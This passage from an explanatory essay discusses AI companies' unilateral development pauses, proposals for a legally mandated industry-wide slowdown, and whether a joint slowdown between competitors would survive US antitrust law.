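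Anthropic's six-week delay, described earlier, didn't follow such an incident. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it postpones pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work. UA.News reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

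Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to impose an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, so he would accept a wait four to six times as long if his competitors had to wait too. This is how a company in an assurance game would behave. A company that wanted only to slow its rivals might make the same proposal, but it would have less reason to start waiting before they did.

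Each of these pauses was unilateral. OpenAI stopped in response to its own failures, and Anthropic chose its own dates. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what stopped and when it restarted. The pauses therefore don't show whether two companies could keep an agreement when breaking it would give one of them an advantage.

The voluntary White House accord has the most members, but companies could meet its deadlines on auditors and internal controls without slowing down. OpenAI presents its agreements with evaluators as part of keeping the accord and does not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating to the easier promise.

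Important parties remain outside any agreement on the pace of AI development. No Chinese developer has joined these American initiatives, and talks between the two governments have produced no limit on development. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that new models need, disagrees that the industry should slow down, according to UA.News. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first essay, so his administration is less likely to organise a slowdown.

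### Whether a joint slowdown would be legal

American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to produce less as one of the worst offences, because it usually raises prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, including price fixing and agreements solely to limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

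Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as a bare limit on output, in which case a good safety reason probably wouldn't make it legal. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in its 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition benefits the public.

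Companies that promise to "collectively slow capability development" take a much bigger legal risk than companies that fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. Congress wrote the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to help companies do research together, not to let them agree to do less. The Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial.

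The American Conservative has good reason to apply the cartel charge discussed earlier to Amodei's plan, because a joint slowdown could be profitable. Each new generation of models costs more to train, so developers that all trained less often would save billions of dollars and could keep selling their existing models. The prospect of profit makes an agreement easier to keep, but customers might face higher prices and slower improvement. Regulators could reduce this danger by letting companies agree to limit only specified dangerous capabilities and leaving them free to compete on price.

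Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from pausing by itself or from admitting evaluators. But it might apply to a public offer to slow down if a named rival does the same, because regulators can treat such an offer as an invitation to collude. Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver, and OpenAI has reportedly asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge an agreement, but its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. A statute could protect companies from both government challenges and customer lawsuits. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, competitors have generally been free to lobby together for a law, even if that law would reduce competition among them. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore jointly ask Congress to impose limits that they might not be allowed to agree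 on privately.
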